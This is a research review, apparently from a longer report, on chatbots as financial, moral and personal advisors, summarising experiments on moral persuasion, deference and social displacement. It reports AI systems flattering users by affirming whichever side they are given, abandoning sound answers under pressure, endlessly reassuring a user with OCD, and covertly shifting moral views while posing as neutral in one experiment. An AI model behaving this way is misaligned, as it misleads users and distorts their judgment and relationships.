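Savers' errors were already correlated before chatbots, because many people used the same sources. In the 2024 FCA survey, 15% of adults had used private money websites for information about investments or pensions in the past year, 11% had used newspapers, television and other media, 8.2% had asked family or friends, and 5.5% had used social media. Readers of a popular newspaper column all get the same tip, and friends encourage each other to buy the same shares. The correlation in errors among chatbot users should therefore be compared with this existing correlation, whose size is unknown, rather than with zero.

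Many British savers may already be making the same large mistake by holding too much cash. Among adults with at least £10,000 in savings and investments, 61% held three quarters or more of it in cash, up from 55% in 2020. Some had good reason, because they expected to spend the money soon. But Mills counts £300 billion in low-interest accounts as a weakness that AI could help address. A chatbot that persuaded these savers to buy diversified funds would reduce the shared error, even if its advice to all of them was slightly wrong in the same direction.

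Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot answers each person privately and appears to take their circumstances into account. Readers of a newspaper column know that other readers have seen the same advice. Two colleagues who each ask ChatGPT about their pensions may not realise that they have received nearly the same answer, and may take their agreement as evidence that the advice is right.

Mills recommends that Britain develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money. It could use current British tax rates and would have no products to sell, which would address several of the faults Which? found. If millions of people relied on it, its mistakes would also affect many of them in the same way, but a public body could look for those mistakes across the whole population and correct them.

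## Moral advice and its effect on moral judgment

Nobody can look up the right answer to a moral question, such as whether a woman should move her father into a care home against his wishes, the way a regulator can look up a tax rate. Thoughtful people disagree about such questions, including those who study them for a living. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from an ethicist's answers to sample cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated the advice of the one who trained it. Developers of general-purpose chatbots have a similar problem, because they have to decide whose moral answers to reward.

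With moral advice, the reasons matter as well as the answer. An antibiotic works whether or not the patient understands it, but there is something odd about believing that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so, as Landes, Francis and Everett point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026). Similarly, someone who breaks off an engagement on ChatGPT's advice owes their partner a better explanation than that advice.

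### Comparisons with a newspaper ethicist

Landes and colleagues cite a study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) say the expert was the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. They repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and a wider range of judges.

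One study compared GPT-4's moral advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times ethics column. It used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, and GPT-4 was given one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. When they rated replies one at a time on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them, the ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not detectably differ. When they had to choose between two replies, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The online participants chose it in 59.6% of cases, the experts in 55.5% and the students in 51.3%, but only the online participants' figure was reliably above half.

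In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | 27.4% |
| Both replies, labelled by source | 46.8% |
| Both replies, unlabelled | 53.7% |

Among people who had not read any replies, 27% said they would prefer to receive moral advice from an AI, while 47% of a group that had read replies found the AI's more useful. Part of this difference may come from the change of question. Both groups that read replies answered the same question, and labelling the replies lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found a similar prejudice. Participants agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a person had written, regardless of who wrote them.

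These ratings measure how useful advice looks to a bystander who imagines having the problem. They don't show that the advice was right, or that anyone who took it behaved better. Meincke and colleagues also acknowledge that participants judged the content and the writing together, and language models write well. The column format also favours a chatbot, because Appiah, unlike a priest or a friend, could not ask the reader a question before replying.

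### Experiments with chatbots built to persuade

Advice can look good without changing people's views. Several 2026 experiments measured whether conversations with AI change moral judgments, but some used chatbots with instructions that no ordinary user would encounter.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They rated each misdeed before and after a separate five-minute conversation with a chatbot. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5 while presenting itself as neutral. In the other four, it chatted about subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated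 the misdeeds again.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Make it more lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

On a measure that combines both directions, the difference between persuasive and neutral conversations was small immediately afterwards (d = 0.18) and somewhat larger two weeks later (d = 0.41). Teng and colleagues also report much larger effects, some above 2, for each direction separately. They describe the influence as growing over time, although the ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those immediately after the conversation.

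The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which makes the result harder to interpret because extreme ratings tend to become more moderate when people repeat them. The researchers found no such drift during a five-minute neutral chat, but after two weeks high ratings had fallen in the neutral condition too. Thinking about any misdeed for five minutes might also moderate an extreme view, and the neutral chat, which was about cats, doesn't control for that. The evidence for an immediate shift is fairly convincing, but it is less clear how much of the lasting shift came from persuasion.

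Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the manipulation, but people could have noticed it and still found the two equally convincing. The conversations had no lasting overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up two versions of GPT-4o, each with a fixed moral theory. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total benefit. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas three times: alone, a week later after discussing each dilemma with one of the two versions, and alone again two weeks after that.

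The researchers scored each person on both ways of thinking. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act does enough good that the two theories conflict. In the rest, it does too little good, so both theories reject it. The standard formulas are:

utilitarian score = share rejected when the theories agree − share rejected when they conflict

deontological score = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

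A person might reject nine of the ten harmful acts on which utilitarianism and deontology agree, and four of the ten on which they conflict. That person's utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and their deontological score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The same person can therefore score high on both.

After the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontology than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on utilitarianism (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large, but participants judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so they may partly have remembered the conclusions they reached with the chatbot.

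A second experiment with 274 Americans suggests that the influence can extend to other subjects. After discussing dilemmas with the chatbot, participants considered 11 policy proposals it had not mentioned. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in deontological thinking made people less willing to vote for each of them, including abortion rights and the torture of terrorists. The utilitarian version had no comparable effect. The proposals don't all belong to one political side, so the deontological chatbot may have made people more reluctant to approve any change. These estimates cover only the influence that passed through people's scores for moral thinking, which is less direct evidence than a comparison of how the groups would vote.

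A single written argument can also persuade people. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five. Participants then read a ChatGPT argument against whichever answer they had given. When the sacrifice meant pulling a switch, 32% reversed their judgment, and when it meant pushing a man off a bridge, 37% did. Some might have changed their minds anyway, and the study had no comparison group that read no argument. People who had been less confident in their first answer were more likely to reverse it, but trust in AI did not predict reversals.

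### Experiments closer to ordinary advice

Landes and colleagues used problems that people might put to a chatbot. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. In their first study, 189 people in Britain judged six such dilemmas on a scale from −50 (act in one's own interest) to 50 (put others first), after reading four sentences of advice. People advised to favour self-interest gave answers about 13 points closer to that end of the scale than people advised to favour others. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher made no detectable difference to these judgments, though participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

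A chatbot's earlier bad advice made no detectable difference either. In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for help with other problems, and half of them got deliberately useless replies. For example, it advised one participant whose teammates weren't doing their share to try interpretive dance and potted plants. The participants who got useless replies rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but the moral advice it gave next influenced them about as much.

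The third study, with 663 people, varied the justification for the chatbot's advice. Each participant gave a judgment, used the chatbot and then read its advice to choose the selfish option. The advice came with sensible reasons, with only a neutral summary of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Advice with sensible reasons was not detectably more persuasive than advice with only the summary. Judgments in those two groups combined moved 8.4 points towards selfishness, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Judgments in the group that read absurd reasons moved about 7 points the other way.

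Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. That is plausible, but anyone reading the dilemma can see the reason for selling the laptop to the stranger, which is an extra $100. A bare recommendation may have prompted people to give more weight to a reason they already had. A fairer test of deference would use dilemmas in which the advisor knows of a consideration that most people would miss.

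The same pattern appeared in a trolley experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports that 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. On this account, people are already tempted to let someone else decide, and chatbots let them do so at any hour.

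*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the reasons given for a moral verdict mattered a great deal to its influence. In the experiment, 165 people in Russia judged moral dilemmas. A control group heard no verdicts, while the others first heard verdicts that contradicted the usual answer. These came from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call, from a synthetic voice that gave only an answer, or from the same voice with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The experiment used recordings rather than a real AI.

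People conformed more to the voice that gave reasons than to the one that did not (d = 0.80), and about as much as to the human majority. The answers participants gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately in 56% of cases with the actors and 2.6% with the reasoning voice. Venerina and colleagues take this to mean that the reasons changed people's minds, whereas the actors mostly produced public agreement. It might also mean that people feel less need to pretend in front of a machine.

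These results may differ from those of Landes and colleagues because the advisors recommended different things. Selling a laptop for more money is selfish but easy to defend. A verdict that contradicts most people's moral sense needs some defence, and participants who heard such a verdict without reasons often assumed that the AI was faulty or half-trained. Reasons may therefore matter most when advice is surprising.

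Even the study by Landes and colleagues differs from ordinary use, because the researchers chose which side the advice would take. Someone who asks a chatbot about a real promise to an uncle can describe him, argue and ask again, and the chatbot can recommend either option. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues came closer to ordinary use, because participants had live conversations with a model that suggested its own sums. The researchers detected no change in how much people gave. The 2026 experiments show that AI can shift moral judgments when someone steers it, but they are much weaker evidence that everyday conversations do.

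### The same dilemma told differently

Like companies, users can steer a chatbot's verdict, sometimes without meaning to. In 2023, the three researchers who ran the trolley experiment asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five, changing only the wording. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. People who read the advice tended to follow it but did not believe it had swayed them, according to Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*.

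Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether the way a quarrel is told changes a model's verdict. They took 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, rewrote each in several ways that kept the underlying conflict the same, and asked four models who was to blame. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance would produce, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4–13% of cases when they judged the original text repeatedly. Changing the point of view, for example by having a neutral narrator tell the story and call its author "the main person", altered 24.3%.

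Small additions to the post also shifted the verdict in predictable directions. The models blamed the author more if the post mentioned that most people thought the author had overreacted, and often did the same if it included "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The format of the question had the largest effect. The researchers asked for a judgment in three formats, one of which requested the explanation before the verdict, and the models gave the same answer in all three only 35.7% of the time.

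Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A first-person story also shows how its author sees the quarrel, and people take that into account too. The verdicts changed most in morally ambiguous cases, where human judges would probably also disagree. But people most want advice in those cases, and a user who receives one confident answer has no sign that telling the story differently would have produced another. A user can easily check by retelling the quarrel from the other person's side and comparing the two answers.

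A related study suggests that models can't tell good moral objections from bad ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models changed 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and 32% of their right answers when pushed towards a wrong one. On moral questions, both rates were about 37%.

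The moral result may have more to do with the test than with the models. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark, dividing them into right and wrong is effectively random, and one would expect equal rates in both groups. The models are also old, the best known being GPT-4o. Tests by Pulipaka and colleagues showed that newer models still abandon sound positions under pressure, but didn't establish that they follow good and bad moral objections equally.

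### Whether moral views converge or fragment

If millions of people take moral advice from a few models, their views could grow more alike. That would require the models to lean in the same direction and their users to follow. A shared lean would resemble the correlated errors that can arise in financial advice.

There is some evidence that different chatbots share biases in their moral advice. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans. The models consistently preferred inaction to action in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". A chatbot biased toward "no" might give that answer both to someone who asks whether to report a colleague and to someone who asks whether to keep quiet about him. That bias doesn't reflect the moral outlook of any particular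 group of people and could be an accident of training. But if these biases carried over into ordinary advice, they would make many users a little more likely to leave things as they are.

Other chatbot values are deliberate, such as those in the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model with fixed principles could become a tool of "moral engineering", even if its designers only wanted it to behave ethically. In their experiment, the two versions of GPT-4o pushed users apart, which suggests that companies with different principles could do the same.

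Flattery works against convergence in users' moral judgments. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that in nearly half of the Reddit quarrels, models affirmed whichever side they were given. A chatbot that does this leaves both people more certain that they are right. Personalisation could have a similar effect if a model frames its advice to suit what each user values most, such as loyalty for one and fairness for another.

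A simple calculation shows how much depends on which tendency is stronger. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, advice for opposite ends of a 100-point scale left people's judgments 13 points apart, as if each person had moved 13% of the way towards the advice:

new view = 0.87 × old view + 0.13 × advice

Suppose two friends start at 20 and −20 on the scale, 40 points apart.

| Advice | First friend | Second friend | Gap |
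|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| The same for both (50) | 24 | −11 | 35 |
| Each friend's own side, at full strength (50 and −50) | 24 | −24 | 48 |

If each new conversation had the same effect, five rounds of identical advice would halve the 40-point gap between the friends to 20, while five rounds of flattery would widen it to about 70. A chatbot that only repeated each friend's existing view would leave the gap unchanged. None of the experiments tested whether such shifts add up over repeated conversations.

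Chatbots could make people's general moral principles more alike while making people disagree more about who is at fault in particular disputes. They might teach all their users that everyone is entitled to set boundaries, for example, while assuring each party to a quarrel that the other has crossed them. A survey of abstract principles would then show only the growing agreement.

The experiments so far can't show which tendency is stronger, because the longest follow-up was two weeks and the researchers chose the direction of the advice. To measure a change in society, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use different ordinary chatbots, or none, for many months. They would need to record both the average moral view in each group and the spread around it, because the spread could shrink or grow while the average stayed the same.

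### Moral deference and moral skill

Suppose that chatbots did give good moral advice. Philosophers disagree about whether people should then follow it.

The case for an artificial moral advisor starts from human weaknesses. Someone deciding whether to give evidence against his brother is biased, may be frightened, and may forget anyone his silence would harm. Landes and colleagues trace several versions of the proposal. Savulescu and Maslen imagine an AI that would reduce its user's biases. Lara and Deckers prefer one that asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the conclusion to the user. Dietrich would let machines take over moral decisions completely.

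Opponents of moral deference object to it whether people defer to a machine or to another person. In Landes and colleagues' summary, they argue that people who defer may stop growing morally, may act on values that are not really theirs, and may contribute less to the arguments through which a community works out what it believes. The philosopher Shannon Vallor also warns of moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to judge for themselves because they no longer practise. For example, someone who always asks a chatbot how to apologise may never learn what an apology needs.

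The best answer to these objections is that moral decisions mainly affect other people. A landlord may sincerely reason his way to evicting a family that has fallen one month behind. If he had deferred to an advisor who told him to wait, he might have understood less, but the family would still have a home, which seems more important than his moral growth. People who don't defer to an advisor also often act on anger, habit or a biased friend's opinion, rather than on the careful reflection that the objections take for granted.

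This answer assumes that the landlord can tell a good advisor from a bad one, but moral advice has no record of results as medical treatments do. Participants in the study by Landes and colleagues did have a record of a chatbot's earlier advice, but the chatbot's influence wasn't detectably smaller when that advice had been useless. A chatbot also isn't impartial if its verdict depends on who tells the story. If the landlord describes the tenants as unreliable people who have done this before, the chatbot may well tell him to evict them.

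Even a reliable advisor might not make its users better people. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that it is easier for AI to let people act as if they had a special form of intelligence than to enhance them. A user who follows moral advice may do the right thing without becoming better at recognising it. That matters when the advisor is wrong, or when the user has to make a decision mid-conversation and has no time to ask for advice.

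Users can judge a chatbot's moral arguments on their merits, even if the chatbot is unreliable. For example, a chatbot might point out that an elderly father could resent losing his garden more than his house, and his daughter can consider whether that is true of him without trusting the chatbot. Used this way, chatbots could give people more practice in moral reasoning than they would otherwise get.

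The studies by Landes and by Krügel suggest that people often don't use it this way, since sensible reasons added little to a bare recommendation. But absurd reasons put people off, so they were reading the advice with at least some care. In both studies, people were given a finished verdict, which invites them to accept or reject it. A chatbot that first asked the daughter what her father had said he wanted might get her to do more of the thinking.

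Nobody in these experiments used a chatbot for long enough to lose or gain a skill. To test for deskilling, researchers could give one group a chatbot that delivers verdicts, another a chatbot that only asks questions, and a third no chatbot. Months later, they could have all three groups work through unfamiliar dilemmas alone, and see who noticed the interests at stake and who could explain a decision to someone it would hurt.

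## Whether chatbots displace friends, family and communities as advisors

A daughter who uses a chatbot to decide on her father's care may never discuss it with her brother. Her decision might be just as good without his input, but the two of them will have missed a conversation about their father.

### What asking for advice does besides getting an answer

Asking for advice creates obligations. If a man asks his neighbour how she coped with her mother's dementia, he will find it harder to refuse when she needs a lift to hospital. Asking also spreads knowledge, since she learns that his mother is ill and he learns which care home to avoid. And it gives her a chance to disagree with him, for example by saying that his sister has done more than he admits.

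A friend's limited patience can be useful. In *The Looming Social Crisis of AI Friends and Chatbot Therapists*, Thompson quotes a writer with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose relatives had stopped offering reassurance, both because they knew it was bad for the writer in the long run and because they were tired of being asked. ChatGPT usually gave the reassurance, no matter how often the writer asked.

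Seeking advice from friends, family and communities has drawbacks too. A confidant may gossip, or expect a favour in return that the other person can't provide. Someone who asks a chatbot about his drinking avoids both risks, so asking a chatbot instead of a friend isn't always a loss. It is a loss if people end up with nobody who knows them well enough to help or object.

### What people want from friends and from AI

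*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 American adults, on whether a chatbot that agrees with people changes how they feel about those close to them.

In the first study, people described a personal problem and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, people discussed a problem with a version of GPT-4o that either agreed with them or stayed neutral and presented several points of view, then rated the support it gave. The table gives the differences as effect sizes (d).

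| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI (228 people) | Rated higher from the agreeing chatbot than from the neutral one (391 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

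People mainly look to friends and family for understanding and encouragement, and a chatbot that agrees with them seems to provide both. It was no better than a neutral chatbot at providing information, the one kind of support that people wanted equally from humans and AI.

In the third study, each of 592 people named a person they would normally ask about their problem, discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were a little larger when the person named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

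The second effect could plausibly lead chatbots to displace friends and family. A woman who has used a chatbot to talk through a row with her boss may have nothing left to say about it at dinner. But the researchers did not check whether people went on to have the conversation, or whether it took as much effort as they expected.

### Three weeks with an agreeing chatbot

The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people, recruited to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about possibly unwise personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

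Ibrahim and colleagues mostly compare the agreeing chatbot with the neutral one:

| Outcome | Agreeing chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close people rather than the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | no detectable difference (d = −0.03) |
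| Feeling understood by other people | no detectable difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | no detectable difference (d = 0.01) |

By the end, people who used the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than that of the other versions.

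The drop in satisfaction is small, equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower while everyone else answered the same. Both groups were still fairly satisfied with their social lives, and they saw other people just as much.

The gap between how well people felt understood by humans and by the chatbot did change. Humans scored 0.56 points higher than the chatbot in the neutral group, but only 0.13 points higher in the agreeing group. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, which fits the idea that friends seem less satisfying when a machine comes close to matching them. The analysis can't prove this, because the researchers did not vary the gap separately.

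Another possibility is that talking to the chatbot made people think worse of their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a follow-up with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Cheng and colleagues found that approval made people feel more in the right about their quarrels, but they compared approval with condemnation, not with neutrality.

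The trial can't show how chatbot users compared with the group that had no chatbot on satisfaction or time with others, because those questions were in the weekly surveys and that group filled in only the first and last ones. An agreeing chatbot left people less satisfied than a neutral one did, but the neutral one might have raised satisfaction, so people with the agreeing chatbot weren't necessarily less satisfied than they would have been with none.

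Ordinary chatbots probably have a weaker effect than the one studied, because the researchers instructed it to agree with users and many newer models do so less often. However, it kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas commercial products can. The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends or high trust in AI, so any harm may extend beyond an isolated minority.

In the fifth study, 500 people had three short exchanges with each unlabelled version and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the agreeing version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that their preferred version gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it was the most objective. Three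 exchanges with each version can show only first impressions.

### Google DeepMind's five-day trial

The Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a chatbot affects users differently when it has more information about them. In the trial, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days talking to a chatbot about relationship topics, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship. The chatbot had no information about users in one group, summaries of their earlier conversations in another, and a profile based on a long questionnaire in a third.

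Before and after the trial, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert for advice. Participants became less comfortable asking people if their chatbot had no personal information or if it remembered earlier conversations. The questionnaire group did not, and it ended up more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation was (d = 0.29). It may also have been more comfortable asking friends (d = 0.25), but that difference was not statistically significant. After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than any of the three kinds of people.

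Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems obviously mechanical, while one that recalls earlier conversations seems more like a friend and so more easily replaces one. This explanation doesn't account for why the chatbot with no memory had much the same effect as the one that remembered.

Participants also became more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek advice (up 0.17 points), care (0.45) and friendship (0.47) from chatbots, and to share intimate information with AI (0.74). Acceptance of seeking advice ended up slightly lower in the two personalised groups than in the other group, so personalisation did not cause the general increase.

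These changes are hard to interpret because all three groups used a chatbot. People's answers about asking friends for advice might change from one survey to the next even without a chatbot. The comparison between groups is more reliable, but it shows only that the kind of personalisation matters. The trial would have needed a fourth group that spent those sessions on something else to test whether chatbots make people less willing to ask a friend.

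### Whether people see less of each other

In a French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. Loneliness and depressive feelings rose and life satisfaction fell in the first group, compared with the second. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the trial had 12,365 participants, and the chatbot users also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. They nevertheless found the conversations pleasant.

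This is stronger evidence of displacement than the American trial, in which time with others did not detectably change. The two results are compatible. Both American groups used chatbots, so comparing them would miss any loss of time with friends that was common to both. The French trial was also about nine times larger and could detect much smaller changes, so its effects may be small.

However, the French participants talked about personal matters every day because researchers asked them to. Someone who normally consults ChatGPT twice a year, when something goes wrong, might not be affected the same way. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which could make people less inclined to go out. Writing about one's troubles in a diary every evening might have the same effect.

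The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which the university's researchers assigned 296 first-term students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The chatbot didn't make students lonelier, but texting a classmate may also lead to a friendship.

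Other studies are less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and varied whether it spoke or typed and whether the conversations were personal. They detected no effect of these differences on loneliness or on contact with real people. But again everyone had a chatbot, so the results don't show whether using one at all affects either outcome.

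Surveys over longer periods suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. They asked how often people used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*. People tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months after they had used chatbots more in this way, and people who felt more isolated later used chatbots more. But chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions.

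Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Those who used it more intensively at the end spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers measured app use and in-person time in the same final survey, so they can't tell whether using the app reduced in-person time or people who already spent less time with others used the app more. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey. The findings also may not apply to people who ask ChatGPT about a quarrel, since most of them are not looking for a companion.

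### Questions people used to ask strangers

Online forums leave a public record of people asking one another for help, so researchers can count the questions before and after ChatGPT's release. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, the number of new questions per month fell 76%, from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 25,566 in December 2024 (*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, 2026).

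Easy questions declined first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study in which the decline was concentrated among newer users with few ties to the community.

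Asking a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow is probably better for a programmer with an easy question, because the answer comes at once and without condescension. But the community loses an answer that others could have found later, since the chatbot's reply stays in one person's account. Newcomers who never ask a basic question on the site may also not stay long enough to answer someone else's.

Forums for personal problems have not shown the same decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities about subjects such as law, money and health with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot could replace fewer of the posts. They counted posts from December to May in the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts asking for information rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error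 rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

Earlier studies reported declines, including one of about 8% in Reddit advice communities. Ibrahim and Zaki show how such a result could arise even if AI had no effect. They repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found changes just as large, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts to communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years.

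The most relevant communities are the 29 where people want support from another person, including those for grief and relationship advice. Their posts fell by about 2% relative to the hobby communities, too little to distinguish from no change. But their posts had previously grown by an average of about 11% a year by the same measure, so a flat year could mean that some people had gone elsewhere. The earlier yearly changes ranged from a fall of 17% to a rise of 27%, so this method can't be used to determine whether they had.

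Posts written by chatbots could also have hidden a decline in human participation. Using software that detects AI-written text, Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the share of AI-written posts rose by only 2–3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. They found no extra increase in AI-written replies in the informational communities, although the software misses replies from several models.

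The study's main comparison ends in May 2023, when few people were asking chatbots about their marriages. The informational communities did even better in 2024 and 2025, with 24% more posts relative to the hobby communities than in 2021 and 2022, but changes in how Google displays Reddit may have sent people there. This is good evidence that ChatGPT did not quickly empty these forums. It is weak evidence about families, because people who post a problem on Reddit may already have decided not to tell anyone they know.

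### Mentors and congregations

Mentors often give more than advice. A chatbot can improve a student's job application, but it cannot introduce her to colleagues as a mentor can. Julia Freeland Fisher, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a coach named Calvin who worked for a charity that helps students whose parents did not go to university. Long after he had left the charity, he helped a former student, Kiara, get a job at the bank where he then worked. By one estimate, about half of American jobs and internships come through personal connections.

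But few students have a Calvin. American high schools have one guidance counsellor for every 385 students, and universities have one careers adviser for every 2,263. Freeland Fisher and a colleague interviewed leaders and advisers at 30 careers and college guidance organisations. Most agreed that chatbots should take over paperwork and factual questions so that human advisers could spend more time with students. But over half of the leaders also wanted chatbots to offer encouragement or emotional support.

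What funders measure will partly determine whether mentoring survives. Freeland Fisher found that programmes usually count progress, such as completed applications, and treat relationships as a means to it. By that standard, a chatbot that gets the same number of students into university is as good as a mentor and much cheaper. But years later, a student who had only the chatbot might know no one to ask for a reference or help finding a job.

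Some designers are trying to keep chatbots from displacing friends and family as advisors. Uprooted Academy, an online service for students applying to university, asks each student to name up to five supportive people and automatically texts those people updates every two weeks. An aunt who learns that her nephew is stuck on an application can then offer to help. Freeland Fisher reports no trial testing whether such features strengthen students' relationships.

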